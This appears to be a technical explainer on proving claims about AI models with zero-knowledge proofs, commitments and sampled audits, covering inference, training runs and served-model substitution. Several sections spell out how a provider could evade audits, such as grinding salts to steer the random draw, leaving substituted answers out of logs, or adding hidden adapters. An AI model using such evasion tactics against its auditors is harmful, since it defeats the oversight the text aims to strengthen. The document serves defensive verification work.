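The team also ran a test in which each proof confirmed every token of the reply. This took no measurably longer, since the model's pass over the window already includes the work needed to choose a token at each position. The test confirmed 39.1 tokens a second. If each batch again took 223 seconds, this corresponds to about 360 reply tokens per request, with the prompt making up the rest of the window. An auditor who wants evidence about a complete reply should therefore ask for every token to be covered, since this should add almost no time.

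The proof confirms that a token was the committed model's highest-scoring choice, so an honest provider whose model chooses tokens partly at random would fail this check. The provider could turn off the randomness during an audit, or the random numbers could be fixed in advance, as in CommitLLM, and the provider could prove that the model used them correctly. The second option would take some extra computation, and the auditor would have to make sure that the provider couldn't keep trying new random numbers until it got an answer it liked.

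Differences in arithmetic can also cause an honest provider to fail. The team converted a public version of Llama 4 Maverick with four-bit weights to a model that uses only integers. The comparison model for ordinary serving used eight-bit floating-point numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the two versions may choose different ones, and every later token can then differ. The provider could serve the integer model to everyone, which would remove the problem but might affect speed or quality. The auditor could instead accept any token whose score is very close to the highest, but this would give a dishonest provider some room to steer the answer.

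The most restrictive limit is that a request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, including both the prompt and the reply. Many companies put longer instructions than that before every customer's question. Anthropic suggests that before releasing a piece of software, a company could prove that a model had spent at least a million tokens looking for security flaws in it and found none. At 110 tokens a second, the proofs would take about two and a half hours on one H100. But with the 1,024-token limit, the model would have to search about a hundred lines of code at a time, and would miss many flaws that involve distant parts of the program.

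Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, offers a longer window. It says it has made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical, which people had considered impossible. According to noze, Attestable's system handles 16,000 tokens and also requires integer quantisation for matrix multiplications. Attestable calls both limits temporary and describes its benchmarks, which it ran on a single H100, as alpha results. A 16,000-token window would hold a long conversation or a substantial file of code, so proofs would be useful for many more kinds of audit if the system runs at close to FlashProve's speed.

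### How much more work a proof takes

On the same number of tokens, FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times as much when the ordinary server is at its busiest. FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second, so by these ratios each GPU in the ordinary system processed roughly 8,000 to 10,000 tokens a second.

That speed is possible because the comparison covers only *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads a text all at once. Writing a reply one token at a time is usually much slower, because the GPU has to load the weights again for each new token. FlashProve avoids this delay because it can prove a finished reply in a single pass. The overhead would probably be less than 72 times if it were measured against the full GPU time of reading a prompt and writing a long reply. The published ratio is roughly right for a long prompt with a one-word answer.

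The overhead is still far too high for a company to prove every answer. If proving an answer took anywhere near 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, a provider with 10,000 GPUs serving customers would need at least several hundred thousand more for the proofs. At that ratio, proving one answer in a thousand would take only about 7% more GPU time, but the auditor would have to infer statistically whether the committed model gave the other answers.

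Customers also have to wait for the proof. FlashProve follows the "predict, then prove" approach that South and colleagues proposed, in which the answer arrives before the proof. If an attacker has tampered with the server, the customer may act on a harmful answer before the proof fails, and the provider can't take back any secrets the answer revealed. Such a system can help an auditor find out what happened, but it can block a bad answer only if the customer waits for the proof.

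### The price of an evaluation

An audit needs far fewer proofs than a public service. Suppose an auditor tests Llama 4 Maverick on 10,000 questions, each with a window of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 10.24 million tokens. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 would finish the proofs in about 26 hours, while running the model without proofs would take about 22 minutes of GPU time. If an H100 with enough memory and processor cores rents for $3 an hour, the proofs would cost about $78.

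The proofs would take up 188 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive but is inconvenient to publish. Checking them one after another, at 17 seconds each on 24 threads, would take 47 hours, longer than making them. Pogorelec reports that checking a proof on a single thread takes only 21 seconds, so an auditor with 24 processor cores would do better to check 24 proofs at once. With enough memory, that would take about two and a half hours.

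The formal proof of secrecy doesn't cover batches, and a developer who avoids them for that reason would pay more. At 58 seconds each, 10,000 separate requests would take 161 hours on one H100, which would still cost less than $500 at the same rental price.

At these prices, any company that can train a large model can afford to prove its test scores. If the model passed all 10,000 tests, the auditor could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.03% of such questions. But showing a failure rate below one in a billion would require three billion passes, which would take 7.8 million H100-hours, or about $23 million, and produce 56 million gigabytes of proofs.

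Many of the most important tests for advanced models also don't fit in a short window. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, an evaluator may let it read files and run commands for hours, and the record can easily exceed 100,000 tokens. The developer can't divide this record into separate windows of 1,024 tokens, because each of the model's choices may depend on everything that came before. Even without the length limit, proving 100,000 tokens would take longer than the roughly 15 minutes implied by FlashProve's current speed, because the work in standard attention layers grows with the square of the length. A proof about the model's weights also can't show whether the outputs of other programs in the record were genuine.

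## What it costs to prove claims about training

A proof of a test score doesn't show how the developer produced the weights. A copyright holder may care which data went into them. A regulator may care how much computation the training took, because the European Union's AI Act counts a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators have no technical way to check the amount of computation used and rely on developers to report it.

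Besides proving that the declared procedure produced the committed weights from the committed data, a developer might therefore have to prove that the whole run took no more than a declared number of operations.

### Why training is harder to prove than inference

Suppose the lender wants its model to give the applicant (1, 2, 3) a total of 20. The weights 3, 5 and 2 give 19, 1 too low. A step of gradient descent corrects each weight in proportion to the error and to the input it multiplies. With a *learning rate* of 0.1, which sets the size of the step, the corrections are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The weights become 3.1, 5.2 and 2.3, and the total rises to 20.4.

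A proof of this step has to cover calculating the total (the *forward pass*), calculating the corrections (the *backward pass*) and applying the update. In a network with many layers, the backward pass calculates how much each layer contributed to the error. Every matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, so a training step takes about three times as many multiplications as running the model on the same text.

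The optimiser adds more work. Adam, a widely used one, keeps two running averages for each weight and divides one by the square root of the other to set the correction. For a model with eight billion weights, the developer has to carry 24 billion numbers (the weights and both averages) from each step to the next, and prove a division and a square root for every weight.

A developer can reuse one commitment for a finished model, but full training changes the weights at every step, so each step needs a new commitment. A large run can have a hundred thousand steps or more. Once the run is over, the developer knows the weights at the start of each step, so it can prove many steps in parallel. But the total work still grows with the number of steps, and the proofs have to show that each step began with the weights that the previous one produced.

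Rounding also causes more trouble in training than in inference. If the lender stored its weights as whole numbers, an update from 3, 5 and 2 to 3.1, 5.2 and 2.3 would be rounded back to 3, 5 and 2, and the model would never learn. Proofs of training therefore need more precise numbers than proofs of inference, which requires larger lookup tables or more of them.

Ordinary training avoids this problem by using floating-point numbers, but their sums depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU may add numbers in a different order each time, so an auditor who repeats an honest run gets slightly different weights, and the difference grows with each training step.

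### Proofs of single training steps

Early systems, such as ZkAudit, could prove ordinary training only for small networks. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took 882 seconds to prove each training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, according to figures that *zkLLMPoT* takes from the Kaizen paper. Kaizen's main advance was to combine the proofs for successive iterations. Each new proof also shows that the previous one is valid, so the auditor receives one proof of 1.63 MB, which takes 0.13 seconds to check, instead of thousands. Proving a thousand iterations would still take about ten days.

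LoRA fine-tuning is much easier to prove because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small additional matrices. The developer can commit to the original weights once, as for inference. *VeriLoRA*, by Liao, Wang and colleagues, used this to prove fine-tuning steps, including the backward pass and the update, for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The paper appeared at a security conference in February 2026.

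Liao and colleagues measured these times on one A100 chip. Proving a step with a single training example took between 122 and 249 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four. Committing to the weights beforehand took between 156 and 554 seconds. For the model with 3 billion weights, the training step itself took 0.89 seconds and the proof took 122, about 137 times as long. These timings suggest a smaller gap than the slowdown of about a thousand times that Liao and colleagues describe.

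If every example took 249 seconds, proving a fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples would take about 29 days on one chip, or less than a day on 32. At $2 per chip-hour, the proof would cost about $1,400, which many companies could afford for a modest LoRA run.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured VeriLoRA again with texts of different lengths. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving a step on 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds and needed 45 GB of GPU memory. Opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 12.4 seconds regardless of text length, while opening those to the intermediate results took 6.7 seconds for 64 tokens and 67.7 seconds for 2,048. The new measurements are less favourable for verification, which took 14% to 31% as long as proving, or at least 45 seconds for the 2,048-token step.

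A proof can also enforce rules about the training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system whose proof fails if the developer uses an example from outside an approved set, skips or reorders updates, changes the declared settings, or exceeds a quota. Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but they found no reported model size, so its speed is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

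### Tracing stolen data

A proof that a developer trained on a committed dataset doesn't show where the dataset came from. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) describes a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. Handing the records to an auditor could break European privacy law.

In Sharma's system, the bank publishes a commitment to its records. The company publishes commitments to its training data and proves each gradient step using sumcheck and KZG. It also proves whether each training example belongs to the bank's set. Neither side shows the auditor any records.

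Sharma tested this on logistic regression, a model simpler than a small neural network, with 23 facts about each credit card customer. Proving a step took about 3 seconds, the proof was about 80 KB, and checking it took about half a second. Each membership check added 4.5 milliseconds and 20 KB. In the tests, the system identified every record that came from the bank and wrongly flagged no others.

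Sharma acknowledges a serious gap in the system. The company commits to its data table twice, by column for the training proof and by row for the membership check, and nothing yet ensures that both commitments are to the same table. A dishonest company could put the stolen records in the first commitment and harmless ones in the second. The membership check also looks only for exact matches, so changing each customer's income by a cent before training would defeat it.

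### What zkLLMPoT proves

zkLLMPoT, where "PoT" stands for "proof of training", proves a finished model's *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on them. The proof leaves out the training steps, with their backward passes and optimiser updates, so it takes the same time however many steps the run had.

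The loss can still be good evidence that a model has learned from a certain kind of text. *zkLLMPoT* cites earlier work in which further training on biomedical papers lowered the loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct token rose from about 27% to 37%. An auditor could set a limit between the two losses, and the developer could prove that its model's loss was below it. A developer could also commit to an earlier version of the model and prove that the new one has a lower loss.

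None of this proves how the developer obtained the weights, since a company that had stolen a competitor's biomedical model would pass the same test. An unusually low loss on one passage also doesn't prove that the passage was in the training data, because the model may have been trained on other texts that quote it.

*zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on 512 tokens for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion weights. These times are sums of separate benchmarks of the main operations, run on synthetic numbers, rather than timings of complete proofs. Some of the results used in the comparison across model sizes are interpolated. The paper compares its times with Kaizen's 882 seconds, but Kaizen proves a much stronger claim.

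### Re-running parts of a run

An auditor could instead check a sample of the training by repeating it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system of this kind for enforcing rules on large runs. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.)

1. **Log.** At random moments, a chip saves a copy of the weights in its memory and records a hash of them. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only part of it.
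2. **Keep a transcript.** The developer stores the settings, the order of the training data and full copies of the weights from regular points in the run. It gives the inspectors hashes of these records.
3. **Inspect.** Inspectors pick some of the developer's chips at random, read the hashes on them and look for signs of tampering.
4. **Re-run.** The developer has to show which transcript led to each logged copy. Starting from one stored set of weights, the inspectors repeat the training up to the next and compare the results.

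The two results will differ slightly because of rounding, so the inspectors accept any difference below some limit. The re-runs take place on a small computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, which keeps the developer's data and weights private.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. If a company owns 100,000 H100 chips and secretly uses about 4,000 of them for a year, it can complete a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Each randomly chosen chip has about a 4% chance of having taken part, so inspecting 60 over the year gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one that did. Shavit estimated that finding runs of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employs.

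The re-runs are the weakest part of the plan. Early *proof-of-learning* schemes also check stored training records through re-runs, and researchers found ways to fool them with forged records. Shavit suggests making forgery harder by having the developer commit to its settings and data order before training, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will log. The developer should also have to generate the starting weights from a short public recipe. Otherwise, it could split a long run into several short ones and claim that each began from fresh weights.

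### A blueprint for large runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a blueprint that combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs so that auditors would not have to repeat any training themselves.

1. **Commit before training.** The developer publishes a hash that fixes the architecture and training method, along with Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights. The architecture stays private.
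2. **Prove an opening step.** The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the committed method.
3. **Commit during training.** At every step, the developer hashes six sets of intermediate results in each layer and publishes the roots in a chain, so that it can't change them later.
4. **Watch the network.** Devices that belong to the auditor hash the data passing between the developer's servers. Without this independent record, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened.
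5. **Prove samples.** The auditor picks a step, a set of intermediate results from it, and some random entries. The developer reloads the weights, repeats the step, and proves that those entries are correct and match the published roots.

The proofs could also enforce a limit on computation. Each one would include a running total of the operations so far and show that the total was still below the declared maximum.

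Unlike VeriLoRA or Kaizen, the blueprint would prove the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed. The proof breaks each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all integers, and checks that the hardware multiplied, added and rounded them correctly. But CommitLLM's shortcut for checking whole matrix products requires exact arithmetic, so the auditor has to check individual entries here instead. If 1% of the entries in a matrix are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries will miss all the errors with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

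Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. They assume a training budget of $100 million.

| Source of extra cost | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for improved software; a simpler version added 1.6–3.3% |
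| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimated, for 81 terabytes |
| Proving the sampled results | About 0.33% | Estimated |

The largest overhead was therefore measured, but on a model about 58 times smaller. The overhead of repeatable arithmetic rose from 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with texts of 8,192, so it could exceed 10% with longer ones. The tests also left out a common way of dividing a model, which splits each matrix across the chips inside one server. When a model is divided this way, the available repeatable settings cut the speed of communication between chips by 64–89%. The team thinks custom software could avoid most of this loss.

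The proofs may take more work than estimated. The estimate assumes 2,048 tokens per training step, but a step in a run of this size usually covers millions. Each weight's correction is a sum over all the tokens in the step, so checking it completely would take far more work, unless the auditor also sampled which chips to check.

The team estimates that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months and lists 13 open problems. The riskiest, in its view, is proving a complete backward pass in floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done even for a language model with a million weights. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Both are important in current frontier models.

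### Two very different estimates

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check each other's compliance with AI rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute to it an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

The estimate is plausible for older methods of proving a full training run. A GPU probably takes several milliseconds to run an ordinary training iteration of VGG-11, so Kaizen's 882 seconds would be around 100,000 times as long. VeriLoRA's measured overhead is much lower, but it proves only LoRA training.

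The blueprint's overhead of 2–10% doesn't contradict Baker and colleagues, because it doesn't cover proving a whole training run. The blueprint assumes that a GPU can prove about a million constraints a second and that each multiplication, with the addition that follows it, takes about 90 constraints. A GPU could therefore prove about 11,000 multiplications a second, while an H100 can perform up to about 500 trillion. Proving a whole run this way would take tens of billions of times as much work as the training, far more than the estimate of 500,000 times.

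The blueprint's proofs would require a feasible amount of computation because, at the planned level of sampling, they would cover only roughly one multiplication in three trillion of the training run. The auditor's confidence in the rest would come from the published hashes, the network records and the developer's inability to predict which parts will be sampled.

### What sampled steps can miss

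As with stored files, random samples easily catch large-scale cheating. If a developer secretly trains on twice as much data as it committed to, half of the examples it uses will be missing from the committed dataset, and checking seven at random will expose this more than 99% of the time. If it uses only 10% more data, 49 checks achieve the same detection rate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only that a developer stayed within a limit on computation would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

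A single dishonest step is much harder to find. A developer could train honestly for all but one of 100,000 steps, and at that step replace the weights with a set from another run. The plan includes about 10,600 challenges, so the auditor has at most an 11% chance of looking at that step. Most of the challenges examine only one operation, and only ten cover a complete step. The auditor could also miss a small change within a step it checks. A typical set of intermediate results has about 34 million entries, so 4,605 samples have a 1 in 7,300 chance of including a particular entry.

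Polynomial commitments could close part of this gap. Measured in tenths, the lender's weights change from 30, 50 and 20 to 31, 52 and 23 in one training step, and the corrections are 1, 2 and 3. If the lender commits to all three lists as polynomials, the auditor can open them at a random point, such as 4. There, the old weights give 550 and the corrections give 57, which add up to the 607 given by the new weights. In a large field, this check would almost certainly catch a false update to any weight, so the developer could not swap in other weights between steps.

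The auditor would still need evidence that the corrections came from the data. Floating-point rounding would also break the simple equation, and Adam's divisions and square roots would need their own proofs.

Hardware faults make rare cheating even harder to identify. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without any warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. An auditor who treated every mismatch as fraud would accuse honest developers, but one who ignored isolated mismatches could miss rare cheating.

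### Runs that nobody declared

A commitment can support some negative claims. Suppose the lender commits to a sorted list of the customers in its training data, numbered 14, 20 and 31. To show that customer 17 is not among them, it can prove that the list is sorted, then open the entries for 14 and 20 and show that they are adjacent. Similarly, a developer could prove that a committed run stayed under a limit on computation or included no reinforcement learning.

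These claims all concern data or a run that the developer has committed to. Commitments can't prove that no other run took place, because a developer could train a model secretly without committing to it. Shavit notes that companies could publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, but that this wouldn't prove they hadn't also trained undisclosed models.

A secret training run can contribute to a declared one. A developer could train a powerful model on undeclared chips, use it to write millions of training texts, and commit to those texts as the dataset for a smaller model. The smaller model's proofs would be correct, but its declared training would leave out most of the computation that produced its abilities.

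To rule out other runs, an inspector has to account for how the chips were used. Baker and colleagues divide this task into checking what known data centres did with all their computing time and checking that there are no hidden ones. Proofs of training can help with the known data centres. A company with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days to account for in a 30-day month. If its proven runs accounted for 95% of them, the remaining 15,000 would still be enough to train GPT-3 about four times, by Shavit's estimate that training it once takes 3,640 H100-days at full speed.

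Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to find what the declarations leave out. Security features in the chips could record their activity, network devices could inspect the data passing between them, and power meters could reveal whether a data centre was doing more work than it reported. They expect countries to be able to evade these measures until the technology improves considerably.

The other methods rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Training a large model has usually involved hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta listed 529 to Llama 3. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people would then need to know about a secret run.

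## Whether the committed model is the one in use

A lender could have the weights 3, 5 and 2 audited, publish a commitment to them, and then score its customers with different weights. The commitment would still be binding, and every proof about it correct. Pogorelec points out that outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one a company serves.

Providers can have ordinary reasons for switching models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a provider can save money by using a smaller model or a heavily quantised copy. It may also send requests to another version when the advertised one is busy. Customers then get answers from a model that nobody audited, even if the provider means no harm.

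### What the answers give away

Customers who suspect a substitution can usually examine only the text of the answers. In earlier work, classifiers trained to identify which of several unrelated models wrote a text were right about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish each of four models from its eight-bit copy, and accuracy was between 49% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Test scores were also close. On a broad knowledge test, the original Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and an eight-bit copy scored 77.8%.

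The team also tried a statistical test that compares a service's answers with those of a reference copy. When the provider replaced only 20% of the answers at random, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

Checking whether a service's answers exactly match a local copy's can't establish whether the service is using the committed model, because honest services' answers vary too. Even with random word choice turned off, commercial services' answers never exactly matched a local copy's across 100 questions.

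A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), allows for these honest differences:

1. The auditor sends the service a few hundred ordinary prompts and uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how improbable each answer is.
2. It converts each result to a score. If an answer's total improbability, on a logarithmic scale, should be about 40 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer at 58 scores 3.6.
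3. It adjusts the assumed *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are, until the scores average about zero. This absorbs most differences in settings, because they shift all the answers together.
4. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When 10% of the answers came from another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in fees. In one setting, it never detected the substitution, even with twice as many requests. The substitute there was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. When another company ran that release, the method detected it 69% of the time.

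The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to calculate the scores, so outsiders can't use this method on a secret model.

### Sampling real traffic

A commitment to the weights makes a stronger check possible, and it works for secret models. South and colleagues proposed challenging a provider to prove randomly chosen answers. The challenges provide better evidence if the provider has to log every answer before anyone chooses which ones to check:

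1. **Log.** For each answer, the provider hashes the prompt, the answer, the settings, the random numbers used to choose words and a random salt. It gives the customer the hash and the salt as a receipt.
2. **Publish.** At the end of the day, the provider builds a Merkle tree over all the hashes and publishes the root and the number of entries.
3. **Draw.** A public source of randomness then picks the entries to check.
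4. **Prove.** The provider opens those entries and proves that the committed weights produce the logged answers.

Suppose a service gives a million answers a day and proves 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. Proving an answer with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, so the proofs add about 7–9% to the provider's GPU time. If 1% of the answers came from another model, the chance that none of those answers is among the 1,000 checked is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

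| Answers from another model, out of a million | Chance that 1,000 proofs detect it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | about 99.995% |

To catch 1,000 substituted answers in a single day with 99% confidence, the auditor would need about 4,600 proofs, which would add 33–43% to GPU time. If the provider substitutes 1,000 answers every day, an auditor who can wait needs less computation each day, because 1,000 proofs a day have a 99.3% chance of exposing the substitution within five days.

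As with weight openings, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of answers. For a service with 100 million answers a day, 1,000 proofs would add less than 0.1% to GPU time and would almost certainly reveal a substitution affecting 1% of answers.

These figures assume that the substitute's answers differ from the committed model's. If the service only answers yes or no, and a cheaper model agrees with the committed one 90% of the time, only 1,000 of 10,000 substituted answers would fail a check, and the chance of detection would drop to 63%. A provider could also use a different model for longer conversations without being detected, because FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens per request.

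### What can go wrong with the sample

The provider must publish the log before the auditor draws the answers to check. Otherwise, the provider could wait for the draw, run the committed model on the selected prompts, and log the new answers in place of the ones it sent.

A provider could also leave the substituted answers out of the log, or log honest answers that no customer received. The receipts let customers detect both. A customer can recompute the hash from the conversation and ask the provider to show that it is in the published tree. If the provider falsified 10,000 entries and one customer in 1,000 checked, the chance that at least one would notice is again about 99.995%.

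The provider must not be able to predict or influence the draw. A provider that knew which positions the auditor would pick could use the committed model only for those. If the positions were derived from the Merkle root itself, a provider that had substituted 1% of its answers could keep changing one salt, and therefore the root, until the draw missed every substituted answer. This would take about 23,000 attempts on average, each with about 20 hashes, and a computer could finish in a second or so. The randomness therefore has to come from another source, after the provider publishes the root.

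The audit must count a refusal to prove an answer as a failure. Otherwise, the provider could blame a disk fault whenever the draw included a substituted answer. An auditor might forgive a few failures because honest providers occasionally lose records, but forgiving up to three failures in 1,000 sampled answers would raise the chance of missing a 1% substitution from 1 in 23,000 to about 1 in 100.

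Someone also has to pay for the proofs. South and colleagues propose rewarding a challenger when an answer fails the challenge. If a proof costs five cents and 1% of answers would fail, the reward would have to be $5 to cover a challenger's costs on average. It would have to be much larger to make rare substitutions worth looking for.

### What the weights leave out

Even if every answer came from the committed weights, customers could be using a system that behaves differently from the one the auditor tested. *API-TAIL* sorted 36 services by how they ran two open models. Ten used four-bit weights, added their own instructions to the prompt or ignored the temperature customers requested. An earlier study by the same team found that one model developer's own service penalized repetition.

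An audit of the whole system would need to cover at least these parts:

| Part of the system | How it affects the answers | What the provider would need to commit to or log |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model instructions that users may not see | The instructions, which the proof treats as part of the input |
| Sampling settings | Control how the model chooses among likely words | The settings and random numbers for each answer |
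| Tools | Supply search results, files or program output | Everything the tools returned |
| Filters | Block or replace some requests and answers | The filter's code and weights |
| Routing | Sends requests for one product to different models | The rule for choosing and a commitment to each model |
| Later fine-tuning | Changes the weights or adds an adapter to them | The new weights or the adapter |

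Adapters are easy to overlook because they can leave the original weights unchanged. Suppose the lender keeps 3, 5 and 2 in its committed file but adds an adapter of 1, 0 and 0 whenever the model runs. The applicant (1, 2, 3) now gets a total of 20 instead of 19, and the model approves the loan. An inspector who checked only the file would find that it still matched the commitment. A proof of the answer would expose the change, unless it allowed the lender to use any adapter.

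Filters need their own proofs, because if a developer passes a safety test with a filter in place and later switches it off, every proof about the main model will still be valid. Tools are harder to cover, because logging their output doesn't show that the output was genuine.

### Signed model files

Companies already use cryptography to identify models, but mainly to protect people who download them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The publisher hashes each file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens), then signs the list of hashes. Anyone who has the files can recompute the hashes and check the signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the files came from the expected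 publisher and nobody has altered them since they were signed.

OpenSSF reports that it and its partners have built the standard into two large model libraries, Nvidia's NGC and Google's Kaggle. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every use. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies that run the models still have to set up this check by hand.

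A remote customer would learn nothing even from an automatic check, because the customer never sees the files and has to trust that the provider ran them. In a draft internet standard for tracking models from training to use, Sharif writes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a specific model version.

People who run models on their own computers often don't use the signed files either. They typically download a smaller, quantised copy, which someone other than the original developer may have made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded collections of such copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the copies exactly from the original.

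The missing detail can be as small as a compiler setting. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once, while others round after each step. This difference can change the quantiser's scaling factors and therefore the stored weights. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four collections that had disclosed their other inputs, but they could not reproduce any of the main four-bit files from the published information. After they supplied the compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each tensor, seven of eight files matched exactly on standard PC processors.

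The maker of a quantised copy could sign it, but the signature would show who made the copy, not whether it came from the signed original. To establish that, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same file, or the maker has to prove that it converted the original correctly. Liu and Tsai found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

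### A register of versions

Developers update their models, so an auditor needs to know which commitment applied on which day. A public register could list successive commitments, along with the dates when each version was in use. It would need several features:

- **A permanent record.** The developer must not be able to remove or backdate entries, or show different registers to the auditor and the public.
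- **Complete entries.** Each one should cover the system prompt, filters and other parts of the system, as well as every quantised copy in use.
- **A link to an audit.** A new version needs either its own audit or evidence that an earlier one still applies, such as a proof that only certain layers changed.
- **A link to the answers.** Each entry in the traffic log should name a version in the register. Otherwise, a provider could go back to an old version with known faults and still produce valid proofs.

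Model signing already offers a way to keep the record permanent. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a software package for the standard, signatures made with the free service Sigstore go into a public log that only allows additions. Anyone can check a short proof that a signature is in the log. If independent observers save copies of the log's root and compare them, the operator can't show different people different histories without being found out.

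Frequent updates would be easier to register if the developer didn't have to process the whole model each time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning often changes only some of the weights, and calls for measuring and signing just those. With KZG commitments, the developer can commit to the change alone and add the result to the old commitment. FlashProve's hash-based commitment can't be updated this way, so the provider would have to commit to each new version from scratch.

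A register also has to allow for overlapping versions, because companies often test an update on a small group of customers first. If the register listed two versions for the same day without a rule for which customers got which, the provider could use whichever it preferred for any answer.

### Models with no outside users

Receipts work only if someone outside the company has a reason to check them. South and colleagues note that many important models have no public interface, such as those that screen job applications or those that police use internally. The people affected could still hold receipts. For example, an employer could give each applicant a hash of the application and the model's score, and an applicant who suspected discrimination could demand a proof.

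An AI developer that uses a model only for its own research has no outside customers to notice answers missing from its log. Suppose the model gives a million answers, 10,000 of them from an unaudited version, and the developer logs only the other 990,000. All 1,000 sampled proofs would pass. Employees could keep receipts and report any that were missing from the log. But if AI agents send most of the requests, nobody may read the answers, let alone check the log.

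The auditor would therefore need an independent measure of how much the model was used, such as the network and chip records proposed for checking training runs. If the chips did enough work for two million answers and the log contained one million, the developer would have to account for the rest. This comparison could expose a large unlogged workload, but 10,000 missing answers out of a million would change the total by 1%, which could easily be within the error of the estimate.

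## What has to be trusted: setup, assumptions, arithmetic and code

A proof about a committed model is useful only if nobody can forge it. With KZG, that depends first on nobody knowing τ, the secret number used to generate the public parameters.

As the toy example showed, a developer who knew τ could open its commitment to a false value. Forging an opening doesn't require knowing the weights, so anyone who knows τ can forge one for any developer's commitment.

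One company could generate τ and promise to delete it. But as Wang, Cohney and Bonneau point out in *SoK*, a survey of more than 40 such setups, nobody can normally prove that they deleted a number, because they could have copied it first. In practice, many people make the parameters in turn:

1. The first participant picks a secret number, say 2, and publishes [1], [2], [4].
2. The second picks another, say 5, and multiplies the second entry by 5 and the third by 25. The list becomes [1], [10], [100].
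3. Each later participant does the same with a new number, and all of them delete their numbers.

After two participants, τ is 2 × 5 = 10, but neither of them knows it. Recovering τ would take every participant's number, so τ stays secret if at least one person deletes theirs. Each participant also proves that they knew the number they used and that it wasn't zero, because a zero would make τ zero regardless of the earlier contributions.

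An auditor that trusts nobody else can take part in the setup. Once it deletes its own number, it knows that the developer can't have τ. Anyone who didn't take part must trust that at least one participant was honest.

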